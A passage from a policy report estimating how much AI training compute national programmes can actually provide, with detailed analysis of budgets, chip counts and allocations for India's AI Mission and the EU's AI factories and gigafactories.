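| How much did the government announce, and over how many years? | Press release, national strategy | Treating private pledges or several years' money as this year's public budget |
| How much did parliament appropriate (vote into a budget)? | Budget law | Treating a plan that the next government may drop as funding |
| How much did the ministry disburse (pay out)? | Year-end accounts, audits, answers to parliament | Treating unspent money as chips |
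| How many chips did it order? | Tenders, contract award notices | Guessing the number from the budget |
| How many have arrived and are running? | Operator's notices and status pages | Counting chips that are still at the factory |
| How many suit large-scale training? | Technical specification | Counting chips meant for graphics or for running finished models |
| How many sit on one fast network? | System design documents | Treating several small clusters as one large one |
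| How many may one team hold? | Call for proposals, list of awards | Assuming one project gets the whole machine |
| For how long? | The same documents | Treating a two-week trial as a three-month run |

### Announced, appropriated and disbursed money

An announcement often covers five years or more, while most parliaments approve spending one year at a time. Some budgets also separate permission to sign contracts from permission to pay, so a ministry can truthfully report a large commitment before it has paid a supplier anything. Delay changes what the money buys. A sum fixed in October 2025, when H100s rented for as little as $1.70 an hour on one-year contracts, buys 43% fewer hours at $3 an hour.

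The *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), is the broadest survey of public programmes. It covers projects outside the United States and China that governments announced or started after November 2022. To be included, a project needs a material contribution, such as money, land or computing time, and a documented government instrument, such as a law, an official strategy or a contract. A speech or a press release about a "strategic partnership" does not qualify. Where the budget is public, the government's share must be at least $2 million for infrastructure, or $250,000 for models and data. The infrastructure minimum is also about the price of renting chips for one 10^24 run.

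The index also gives each project one of four statuses, which correspond to some of the steps in the table:

- **Announced:** the government has made a documented commitment but has no active tender.
- **In procurement:** it has issued a tender or is choosing a supplier, and has allocated funding.
- **In development:** it has signed contracts, and construction or development is under way.
- **Operational:** services are at least partly available.

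"Operational" is therefore weaker than it sounds, since a cluster can qualify while many of its chips are still on order.

By June 2026 the index held 184 projects in 67 countries, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). Governments had added 41 of them in the previous six months, but 40% of the countries had only one project. The money is far more concentrated, with the ten largest spenders accounting for about 90% of disclosed investment and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, which presents the results. Elsewhere, a country's disclosed total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. With $300 million, a country could pay for the final run at 10^26 FLOP, which costs $208 million, but not for a whole programme, which costs four times as much.

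CNAS warns that these totals combine roadmaps, statements of intent, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already spent, because the underlying documents do not consistently separate them. The totals may therefore overstate what governments have paid. They also leave out projects with secret budgets, although the index itself includes those projects if there is other evidence of their scale. The totals give a fair idea of which governments have large ambitions, but dividing them by the price of a training run would not reliably show how many runs a government can afford.

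The University of Cape Town's African Compute Initiative is part of a £58 million ($78 million) partnership, but its own infrastructure grant is about $4.2 million. At $42,900 per installed H100, the price used earlier for buying a cluster, the grant would pay for 98 chips if none of it went on storage or solar panels. One team would need all 98 for almost ten months to reach 10^24 FLOP. But the university hopes to serve about 300 users by the third year, and it has not yet published detailed rules for sharing the machine.

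### Ordered, delivered and running chips

Dividing a project's budget by the price of a chip is a poor way to estimate how many chips it will buy. CNAS lists €25 million ($26 million) for Adastra2, an addition to a French national supercomputer. That would buy about 617 H100s at the same installed price, but Adastra2 has 112 AMD chips, each about as fast as an H100. The listed sum may also cover other things. Some projects have no chip count to check the estimate against, such as 1HealthAI, a planned EU "AI factory" in Spain with a budget of $97 million.

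An order does not guarantee delivery, even when the buyer has the money. On 26 November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026), a Reuters account of that report, adds that partners such as Dell and Supermicro told buyers that Nvidia would not release their orders. It was unclear whether shipments would resume once the companies had worked through new American export rules.

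The US Commerce Department filed those rules on 16 November, and they took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rules, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), require a licence to send advanced chips to the same four countries and to Brazil, because the chips could end up in China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. An American cloud company can therefore import chips into Malaysia without a licence, while the Malaysian government needs one for its own cluster.

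The reported halt may be brief, and Reuters does not name the buyers, so its report is not evidence that any state programme has lost chips. The licence requirement is a more lasting obstacle. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) records that Singapore's government has committed S$270 million to its national supercomputing centre and related training. Any advanced American chips the centre still has to import now need Washington's approval. Brazil would need the same approval for the 965 H100s it could buy for $48 million, including its 16% import duty, to train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3. Nvidia itself can also refuse customers. In July it drew up a list of approved buyers that left out more than half of its Asian customers, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia builds a white list*.

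### Chips that can work together

Some working AI chips are of little use for training a large model. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) sets out what to look for in a specification: support for the short number formats used in training, circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices, and memory that can feed those circuits quickly. Cheaper chips that lack fast memory can still run finished models. A study of public clouds described in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* found AI chips in 33 countries, but infrastructure for training in only 24.

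Pilz and colleagues also count a system as one AI supercomputer only if it is on a single continuous campus. During training, each chip calculates corrections to the model from its own share of the data, and the chips must combine their corrections before the next step. If the links between chips are slow, most of the chips spend their time waiting. Five clusters of 2,000 chips each in five cities can serve as many researchers as one cluster of 10,000, but an ordinary training run would have to fit on 2,000 chips.

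Allocation rules usually reduce the number further, because a public programme serves many universities and companies and tends to limit what each can have. The most useful figure is the largest single allocation, meaning the most compute the programme has publicly given one team for one project. Programmes often publicise their chips more than their allocations. India, for example, had tendered for thousands of chips by November 2025 but did not regularly publish how heavily researchers were using them, according to *Sovereign AI* (2025).

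### The trainable-FLOP formula

Once the chip count, the share and the duration are known, one multiplication gives the largest run:

trainable FLOP = chips × share for one team × seconds × useful speed per chip

Take an invented programme with 10,000 H100-equivalents running on one network, which gives one team 10% of them for the 90 days of the standard run:

1. The team gets 10,000 × 0.10 = 1,000 H100-equivalents.
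2. Ninety days contain 7.78 million seconds.
3. At 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, each chip performs 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in that time.
4. Together, the 1,000 chips perform 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

That is about what DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. It is three times MIRI's proposed cap but less than a third of 10^25 FLOP. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the invented programme | Trainable FLOP |
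|---|---|
| None | 3.1 × 10^24 |
| The team gets 1% of the chips | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| The team gets all the chips | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| The team keeps its 10% for a year | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| Only 6,000 of the chips are running | 1.9 × 10^24 |
| Utilisation is 20% instead of 40% | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| The chips are A100s, miscounted as H100s | 9.7 × 10^23 |

The share of chips given to one team makes the most difference and is the easiest factor for a government to change. A minister who wanted one large national model could reserve the whole machine for it, but others who had expected to use the machine would lose access. Past allocations therefore show what a programme normally supports, but a government that made training a priority could devote the programme's entire largest cluster to it. Even if one team had every chip, the invented programme would need 289 days to reach 10^26 FLOP.

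Many programmes publish awards in GPU-hours, which already combine the chips, the share and the time. One H100-hour provides 1.44 × 10^18 useful FLOP at the standard speed, so an award of a million hours provides 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The team in the example has 2.16 million hours, worth about $6.5 million at $3 per hour.

### Common errors in comparing countries

Counts of a state's AI investment can include data centres that belong to private companies. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls Stargate, a $500 billion data centre project led by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle, a "sovereign compute investment". Its survey of national programmes also includes €109 billion of investment commitments in France, much of it from private and foreign investors. Companies owned about 80% of the AI computing power in the 2025 dataset compiled by Pilz and colleagues, who note that a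 machine's location does not determine who uses it.

Malaysia shows how wide the gap can be between investment and chips one team can use. Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) reports that the country attracted RM123.5 billion (roughly $30 billion) of data centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, and that some of the projects depend on demand from Chinese firms. Yet the trade minister told parliament that the authorities lacked proper records of the country's chip customers, and asked Washington for the importers' names, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). The government could try to rent some of those chips, but would pay the market price and compete with existing tenants. A sounder method is to list public supercomputers, private clusters and cloud regions in separate columns, as *An Evaluation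 Framework for National AI Regulation* does.

**Comparing a five-year total with the cost of one run.** The price of a run should be compared with a programme's annual compute budget or, better still, its largest allocation. Buying the invented programme's 10,000 H100s would cost $429 million, about twice the $208 million rental price of a 10^26 run. The state still could not do two such runs whenever it liked, because finishing even one in 90 days would take 32,150 chips. Over five years of constant use, the cluster could perform 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for six runs of that size if nobody else used it. The team with a tenth of the chips for 90 days would get about 0.5% of that total.

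**Adding speeds measured at different precisions.** Scientific simulations usually need 64-bit numbers, so traditional supercomputer rankings use 64-bit speeds. AI training uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which the same chips process much faster. Some manufacturers also advertise "sparse" speeds, which assume that the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zero. Large training runs rarely benefit from this. Helios, a Polish supercomputer, has 440 Nvidia GH200 chips, each with about the same peak speed as an H100. CNAS lists its two 64-bit speeds, and the chip's specifications give the others:

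| Measure of Helios's speed | Petaflop/s (10^15 FLOP per second) |
|---|---|
| 64-bit, achieved in a benchmark | 19 |
| 64-bit, peak | 30 |
| 16-bit, peak | 440 |
| 8-bit, peak | 880 |
| 8-bit, peak, sparse | 1,760 |

Two countries with identical machines could therefore publish speeds that differ more than ninetyfold. The 64-bit figures make Helios look negligible, but a team with all 440 of its chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in 66 days. Pilz and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing peak speeds at one precision at a time and ignoring sparse figures.

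The safest way to check a system's stated performance is to multiply the number of chips by the 16-bit peak of each. For example, a footnote in Pilz and colleagues' paper puts Summit, the leading AI supercomputer of 2019, at 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP per second, which is ten times too high. Summit had 27,648 V100 chips with a peak of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second each, for a total of about 3.5 × 10^18.

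## India's AI Mission

India can already afford to train a model at 10^24 FLOP. Its government has reportedly subsidised 4,096 H100s for six months for one startup, Sarvam AI, and that many chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in a week. The largest model Sarvam has released from the programme took about three quarters of that compute. A run at 10^26 FLOP would be much harder, because it would need nearly all the training chips on the government's list, and those chips belong to several companies.

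### How the mission works

The Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,372 crore (about 104 billion rupees) over five years. That is about $1.15 billion at an assumed ₹90 to the dollar.

The mission owns few chips. Instead, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) asks cloud companies to bid an hourly price for each type of chip, and the lowest bid sets the official price. The companies it approves buy the chips with their own money and run them in their own data centres. These companies include Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026).

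Startups, small companies, researchers and government bodies apply for access to chips through an online portal. The mission considers who they are, how many hours they want and how much subsidy they need, and reviews large requests more closely (Singh, 2026, *India's AI compute race*). It then pays part of the bill for approved applicants.

The subsidy is usually about 40%, and the published prices fit that figure. PIB's *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025), a release from the government's press office, gives an H100 price of ₹153 an hour on demand, or ₹134.10 on a one-month contract. Two months later, according to Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission* (2025), a minister gave the subsidised price as ₹92, which is 60% of ₹153. The ₹65 an hour that officials quote most often is an average over all chip types, many of them much slower than an H100.

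Even without the subsidy, the price of ₹134 to ₹153 ($1.49 to $1.70) is about half the $3 assumed for the standard run. The unsubsidized price was close to the world price in late 2025, but rents have since risen, so the suppliers could now earn more from other customers.

### Money promised and money paid

Compute is the largest part of the five-year plan. The website veda.ng attributes the plan's breakdown to an answer the government gave the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament, in February 2026.

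| Purpose | ₹ crore | $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 4,563 | 507 |
| Indian foundation models | 1,971 | 219 |
| Finance for startups | 1,943 | 216 |
| Skills | 883 | 98 |
| Datasets | 200 | 22 |
| Applications, safety and overheads | 812 | 90 |

Split evenly, the outlay would give the mission about ₹2,074 crore a year. Only the original budget for 2025–26 came close to that, and the government later cut it to ₹800 crore. The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (2026) lists what parliament budgeted and what the ministry spent in each financial year (April to March).

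| Year | Original budget, ₹ crore | Revised budget, ₹ crore | Spent, ₹ crore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 552 | 173 | 19 |
| 2025–26 | 2,000 | 800 | 257 by 31 December |
| 2026–27 | 1,000 | | |

The ministry asked for ₹2,000 crore for 2026–27 and got half. It told the committee that the mission had spent its early phase setting up institutions, writing guidelines and consulting, and that work had since sped up. The revised and current budgets for the mission's first three years add up to just 19% of its outlay. Even if the mission spends its whole 2026–27 budget, it would need about ₹4,200 crore in each of the last two years to spend the rest on time, more than four times its present budget.

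Funds have arrived even more slowly. IndiaAI, the body that runs the mission, had received ₹401 crore ($45 million), or 3.9% of the outlay, by 9 February 2026, according to the same Rajya Sabha answer.

Subsidies look much larger because the mission counts them when it awards them rather than when it pays them. IndiaAI's portal page *Number of Our Users* lists a total of ₹1,326 crore as "allocated". The Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute, describes more than ₹1,100 crore of compute subsidy as "disbursed", with over 85% going to teams building Indian generative models. But IndiaAI had received only ₹401 crore, so most of this subsidy was probably still a promise to pay for future chip time.

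### From 38,231 listed chips to the chips in use

In March 2026 a minister told the Lok Sabha, India's lower house, that the mission had "onboarded" 38,231 GPUs, according to the news agency IANS (2026). "Onboarded" means that suppliers have agreed to provide the chips, so some may not be running.

| Stage | Chips | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Listed | 38,231 | Lok Sabha answer, March 2026 |
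| Installed | over 17,300 | Press report, June 2025 |
| Committed by suppliers | 33,099 | Press report of a letter from IndiaAI |
| Assigned to users | 12,638 | The same letter |
| In use | 7,418 | The same letter |

The installation figure is old. Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission* relayed it from the Economic Times when the list stood at 34,333. Indian Infrastructure's *More than 17,000 GPUs installed under IndiaAI Mission* reports that NxtGen had by then installed 51% of its chips and Cyfuture only 4%. Cyfuture had made the lowest bid in every second-round category it entered, including the standard H100, so the official H100 price came from a company that had barely begun to install its chips.

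The last three figures also come from the Economic Times, via veda.ng, which warns that MeitY has not confirmed them. By these figures, 22% of the committed chips were in use. *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (telecomlive, 2026) similarly reports that a fifth were in use in March, though both reports may be based on the same letter.

Figures given to parliament leave it unclear how much compute the mission has allocated. In August the government told the Lok Sabha that it had sanctioned 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). Running around the clock, 7,418 chips would provide that many hours in 52 days. Sarvam's reported award is 17.9 million hours, almost twice the total for all the projects.

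The official total therefore seems to leave out most of the model builders, and the subsidy figures support this. The most expensive chip in the 2025 price list costs about ₹405 an hour. Even if the state paid that price in full, 9.3 million hours would cost less than ₹380 crore, far below the ₹1,326 crore of subsidy on the portal. Parliament's figure therefore can't be used to check the reported 22%, and it is a poor measure of how much training the mission has paid for.

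The price list for the mission's 38,000 or so GPUs includes Nvidia's L4, which is meant for running finished models rather than training them and has about an eighth of the H100's 16-bit speed. PIB's *Democratising AI in India* nevertheless describes all the GPUs as "high-end". Business Standard reports 12,896 H100s and 1,480 H200s in the first bidding round. Yotta was to add 8,192 of the faster B200s in the second.

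These 22,568 chips make up 59% of the list and are equivalent to about 32,800 H100s, counting each B200 as 2.25 H100s. The true total may be somewhat higher, since the suppliers also offer AMD's MI300X and MI325X, which can train large models. It could also be lower if some of the H100s are the slower version that plugs into an ordinary server.

### Short leases and idle chips

Users and officials explain the idle chips differently. A senior official told Business Standard that Indian demand was still too low. Telecomlive blames long installation times, slow allocation and the tight finances of the companies that would use the chips. By the figures in IndiaAI's letter, some 20,500 of the committed chips had never been assigned to a user, and about 5,200 had been assigned but were not in use. Most of the shortfall therefore comes before assignment, a pattern that either weak demand or slow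 approval would produce.

Abhijeet Kate of the consultancy digiCloud Solutions told Singh that a seven-day limit on leases creates "real operational risk" for fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a new task. A team could lose its chips in the middle of a run, and Kate says founders want predictable access more than lower prices. A team would need 4,133 H100s to reach 10^24 FLOP in seven days. Sarvam's six-month award shows that the mission makes exceptions for large model projects, so the limit mainly affects smaller users.

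Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research and development arm of the Indian Institute of Science, complains that much of the hardware is better suited to running models than training them. Subbarao also wants multi-year commitments for teams that build foundation models, and contracts that guarantee reliable service, citing past failures of the state supercomputer AIRAWAT.

The ministry's changes of October 2026 targeted the suppliers' problems instead. Officials said they would encourage the cloud companies to sell spare capacity abroad at commercial rates, and would guarantee them five years of paid use in the next bidding round. Neither step lengthens a user's lease. Foreign sales might make the best chips harder for Indian users to get, because suppliers can charge overseas customers more than the official Indian price.

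### Sarvam 105B

Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru startup, was the first company the mission chose to build an Indian language model. In April 2025, the plan was for one model with 120 billion parameters. Sarvam instead released two, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, and anyone can download them. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* states that the company trained both from scratch, entirely in India, on the mission's chips.

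The reported terms are 4,096 H100s for six months at a total cost of ₹246.71 crore ($27 million), or about ₹138 per chip-hour, which is close to the official price. The state would cover 40% of the total, ₹98.68 crore ($11 million), through debentures that may convert into a government stake of 1 to 2% in the company. These terms come from press reports rather than a published contract, but the chip count is probably right because NVIDIA also mentions training across more than 4,096 H100s in a customer profile of Sarvam.

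The 105B model has 10.3 billion active parameters, according to the model's page on the government's AIKosh platform, and Sarvam trained it on 12 trillion tokens. The usual formula then gives its pre-training compute:

6 × 10.3 × 10^9 × 12 × 10^12 = 7.4 × 10^23 FLOP

The smaller model has 2.4 billion active parameters and was pre-trained on 16 trillion tokens, which gives 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Pre-training both models took 9.7 × 10^23 FLOP, so even the two combined would fit under a cap of 10^24.

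Sarvam put the larger model through a reinforcement learning stage covering mathematics, coding, web search and tool use, but gives no compute figure for it. If post-training added more than 35% to the pre-training total, the model would exceed 10^24 FLOP. Post-training would break MIRI's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP well before that. Under MIRI's draft treaty, Sarvam would have needed advance approval to pre-train both models.

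At standard speed, pre-training both models would take about 675,000 H100-hours, less than 4% of the 17.9 million in the reported award. Sarvam also describes test runs, reinforcement learning and generating synthetic training text, which must have used some of the remaining hours. The chips may also have run well below standard speed, and Sarvam may not have used its whole allocation. Still, the gap is so large that a second team with the same award could probably train a model using several times the compute the cap allows.

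Sarvam's benchmark results suggest that a national team working under a 10^24 cap could come close to an American open model of 2025. The company reports that its 105B model scored 81.7 on MMLU Pro, a broad test of knowledge, against 80.8 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. It reports 78.7 against 80.1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 45.0 against 50.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests software repairs. MIRI estimates that gpt-oss-120B took nearly seven times as much compute as the pre-training of Sarvam's model. Developers can tune models to well-known tests, so the two may be further apart in ordinary use.

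The mission has supported several other teams. One of them, BharatGen, is led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay and has released multilingual foundation models. The number of approved proposals grew from twelve in February 2026 to twenty in August, eight of them for small language models.

### Additions in 2026

The mission kept adding chips while many of those it had were idle. At the time of its AI summit in February, the government announced a plan to add 20,000 more. The mission's chief executive expects the next phase of Indian AI research to need over 100,000 chips.

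The bidding round described in October covers 10,000 chips. Until now, suppliers have earned money only when someone used their chips, but in this round the government will buy five years of chip time from the winners and allocate it to users as they apply, an official told Business Standard. Running constantly for five years, 10,000 chips provide 438 million hours. At ₹115 an hour, the average official price after the first three rounds, those hours would cost about ₹5,000 crore ($560 million), more than the mission's entire compute allocation. One year's share would take up the whole 2026–27 budget.

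The final bill could be much lower. Intel's Gaudi 2, a cheaper chip that the official gave as an example, costs ₹57 an hour, which would halve the total. Users might also keep paying 60% of the price. But if the chips sit idle, the state will now bear the loss instead of the supplier. Paying for the hours in advance would at least make it easy for the government to give one team a large block of them.

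By August the state had also ordered its own system of about 1.1 exaflops (1.1 × 10^18 FLOP per second) for a government data centre in Delhi. ANI's report does not give the precision for that figure. The machine equals about 1,100 H100s and could perform 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days if the figure is a 16-bit speed, but only 275 H100s and just under 10^24 FLOP if it is a sparse 8-bit speed.

India is also due to get a supercomputer financed from the United Arab Emirates. The calculations below leave it out because they cover only what the mission's own money buys.

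### What the mission could train

If all 14,376 H100s and H200s from the first round ran together for the 90 days of a standard run, they would perform 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Yotta's 8,192 B200s would bring the total to 1.0 × 10^26. This is a theoretical maximum, because the chips are in different companies' data centres. The B200s alone could reach 5.7 × 10^25 if Yotta has installed them all at one site.

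Individual awards have been smaller. Sarvam's 4,096 H100s would perform 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, or 2.6 × 10^25 over the full six months. This is the best-documented large award, but it may not be the largest, since Sarvam's subsidy is only about a tenth of the total that the model builders have received. An Indian team has therefore already had enough chips for a training run of 10^25 FLOP, the threshold for the EU's extra rules.

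The next table compares the price of each run with the mission's ₹1,000 crore budget for 2026–27. The second column uses the standard $3 an hour, and the third uses the official Indian price for a one-month contract. The last column covers the case where the state pays its usual 40% of the Indian price and the developer pays the rest.

| Run (FLOP) | At $3 an hour | At the Indian price | State's 40% share |
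|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | ₹19 crore (1.9%) | ₹9 crore (0.9%) | ₹4 crore (0.4%) |
| 10^25 | ₹188 crore (19%) | ₹93 crore (9%) | ₹37 crore (4%) |
| 10^26 | ₹1,875 crore (188%) | ₹931 crore (93%) | ₹373 crore (37%) |

These prices cover only the final run. With a fourfold allowance for experiments, staff and failed attempts, a programme at 10^25 would take 37% of the year's budget at Indian prices, and one at 10^26 would cost nearly four times the whole budget. The official price is least reliable for the largest run, because suppliers could earn more by renting out that many chips abroad.

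## The European Union's AI factories and gigafactories

The European Union buys whole supercomputers, whereas India's AI Mission pays for time on chips spread across several companies' data centres. The largest EU machine, JUPITER in Germany, could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 29 hours if one team had all of it, but model developers have had much smaller shares. The best-documented large awards amount to about 10^24 FLOP each. The EU also plans up to seven far bigger sites, called AI gigafactories. Companies were still preparing bids in early December 2026, and the sites may not open until the second half of 2028.

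### The machines running today

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), a body with 38 participating states, buys the machines. Three EU programmes give it €4.1 billion, which national governments match, according to its slides for companies, *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026). The money also pays for quantum computers and research, so not all of it goes to AI.

EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) counts 12 supercomputers as deployed. But one of them, Alice Recoque in France, will not arrive until 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

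An AI factory combines a supercomputer suited to AI with free help for startups and small companies. There are 19 in 16 countries, at a cost of €2.6 billion, but some still lack their main machine. In June 2026, EuroHPC was taking bids for Discoverer++, which it wants to install in Sofia by the end of the year (EuroHPC JU, *Acquisition, delivery, installation and maintenance of hardware and software of Discoverer++*, 2026).

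JUPITER is by far the largest system for training. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), the rulebook for the gigafactories, puts it at around 24,000 H100-equivalents. JUPITER uses the same GH200 chips as Poland's Helios, so the standard speed applies directly.

| Run (FLOP) | With all of JUPITER | With a tenth of JUPITER |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 29 hours | 12 days |
| 10^25 | 12 days | 4 months |
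| 10^26 | 4 months | 3.3 years |

The whole JUPITER machine could perform 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. Germany paid about half of its cost and controls a matching share of its computing time, so EuroHPC could commit only about half of that FLOP total without German agreement.

### How model developers get time

Researchers, companies and public bodies apply for time through EuroHPC's Access Calls. Companies using the AI factories have three routes. The smallest offers 5,000 GPU-hours, the "fast lane" up to 50,000, and the large-scale route more. Even on H100s, 50,000 GPU-hours provide only 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP, so anyone planning a run near 10^24 FLOP has to compete for a large-scale award.

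The European Commission has also run contests for model developers. Its Large AI Grand Challenge of 2024 had four winners: Lingua Custodia, Multiverse Computing, Textgain and Tilde. They shared €1 million and eight million GPU-hours on LUMI in Finland and Leonardo in Italy, an average of two million hours each. Both machines have older chips than JUPITER. At 40% of peak speed, two million hours provide about 9 × 10^23 FLOP on Leonardo's A100s and 1.1 × 10^24 on LUMI's AMD chips. JUPITER could supply two million GPU-hours in three and a half days.

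Tilde, a Latvian language technology company, used its time on LUMI to train TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model for European languages. Training on about 2 trillion tokens took roughly 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, around a third of what the hours could have provided. Test runs and lower utilisation probably account for most of the difference. A consortium of universities and companies used somewhat more compute to train EuroLLM-22B on MareNostrum 5 in Spain. That model has 22 billion parameters and was trained on about 4 trillion tokens, which took roughly 5.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

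Both models used less compute than the 7.4 × 10^23 FLOP that went into pre-training Sarvam's 105B model in India. The gap between the awards is wider, since Sarvam's reported 17.9 million H100-hours could provide about 25 times as many FLOP as a Grand Challenge winner's share. Other European developers may have received more than two million hours, but these models are a fair indication of what EuroHPC's machines have produced so far.

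A later contest, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, has a far more ambitious target, an open model with at least 400 billion parameters. If the model used all of them for each token and the developer trained it on as much text as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, the run would need half of JUPITER for 90 days. A model that used only a fraction of its parameters for each token could need a tenth as much compute.

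### From a €20 billion announcement to a tender

In February 2025 the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced InvestAI, a plan to raise money for AI that included €20 billion for gigafactories. An informal call that year drew 77 proposals for 60 sites in 16 member states, according to the Commission. EuroHPC could not legally support such sites until the EU changed EuroHPC's founding regulation in January 2026. EuroHPC published the formal call for tenders on 30 July.

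By then the headline figure had grown to more than €30 billion. *EU aims to build AI gigafactories of its own* (Shelton, 2026) gives the split as €10 billion from the EU and its member states and €20 billion from private investors. EuroHPC divided the call into two lots and each site into two phases.

| | Medium sites (Lot 1) | Large sites (Lot 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | up to 4 | up to 3 |
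| Minimum H100-equivalents, phase 1 | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum H100-equivalents, phase 2 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per site, phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per site, phase 2 | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |

Member states must at least match the EU's money in both phases. The first phase therefore comes to €1 billion from the EU and €1 billion from the states together, and the second to up to €4 billion from the EU and the same from the states.

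Only the EU's first billion euros was firm at launch, about 3% of the headline figure. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) notes that the rest depends on the EU's next seven-year budget, which starts in 2028 and has yet to be agreed by governments. Without that funding, the seven sites would have no EU support to expand beyond their first-phase size. Four of them would then need only slightly more capacity than JUPITER has today.

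A second limit may reduce even the firm money. In each phase the EU will pay no more than 17% of what a site spends on computing equipment, so a medium site must spend at least €588 million to receive the full €100 million. EuroHPC counts each chip in Nvidia's new Vera Rubin racks as 7.26 H100s, so a site would need 3,444 of them to meet the first-phase minimum. If the consortium bought only that many, it would have to spend €171,000 per chip, including networks and cooling, to receive the full amount.

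### The bids so far

EuroHPC originally wanted all bids by 12 November 2026 but has since moved the deadline several times, first to 3 December. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that no bids had come in by 22 October, three weeks before the original deadline. Bidders for large contracts often submit at the last moment, so this is weak evidence that companies had lost interest.

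Slow national budgets were a clearer problem. In June EuroHPC had told companies that member states' commitments would become binding around 1 October, six weeks before the call closed. On 5 November it extended the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027 so that states could finish their budget procedures, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). At the end of November it also extended the deadline for large sites, to 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026).

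The Commission still expects to choose winners early in 2027. Each winning consortium has up to 18 months from signing its contract to start operating. EuroHPC cannot sign without a firm funding commitment from the host country, so a well-designed project could lose its contract if the host misses its budget deadline. Eighteen member states have joined the purchase, including France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU information site.

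Spain's bid is the best known. Its government and the regional government of Catalonia have formed a consortium with Banco Santander, the builder ACS, Telefónica and Multiverse Computing, one of the Grand Challenge winners. They are competing for a large site, which Europa Press' *La Generalitat presenta la candidatura de gigafactoría de IA* (2026) places in Móra la Nova, in the province of Tarragona. Portugal has planned a bid at the port of Sines, with up to €200 million of public money for computing time, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026).

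Economía Digital's *España y Portugal, sin acuerdo para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) reported that by late October Spain and Portugal had committed €200 million for phase 1 but had not agreed on a gigafactory. That sum is exactly the national share a large site needs in phase 1. Spain had secured only €50 million for phase 2, though states can raise their commitments later. The EU might offer up to €800 million for that phase if states match it.

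The technical rules may also have become stricter. In mid-November, Economía Digital's *Bruselas endurece las reglas de las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that Brussels was demanding more powerful chips, which would push bidders towards Nvidia's most expensive models. It named Germany, Italy and Greece as Spain's rivals. Getting chips may be less of a problem than paying for them, since the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help the winners get hardware.

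### Buying time instead of machines

EuroHPC will own Discoverer++ but not the gigafactories. The amended regulation let the EU and member states either contribute to the cost of the equipment or promise to buy computing time of equivalent value. They chose to buy time, as Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains. Private consortia will pay to build and run the sites. EuroHPC estimates that each site will need an investment of at least €4 billion to €5 billion, not counting running costs. Public payments start only when a site is working and last five years.

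This protects taxpayers from paying for a site that never opens. It also gives public authorities much less control over the site than they have over JUPITER. They get a guaranteed share of the computing time, which the operator schedules alongside its commercial customers' work. If they want to train a large model, they can ask for one undivided block of chips, but the operator only has to make its best efforts to provide it.

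EuroHPC also intends to use some of its computing time for work other than training. Under the first contracts, half the public computing time at medium sites and 40% at large ones will go to ready-made services, such as access to finished models for public administrations and small companies.

### Will private customers fill the rest?

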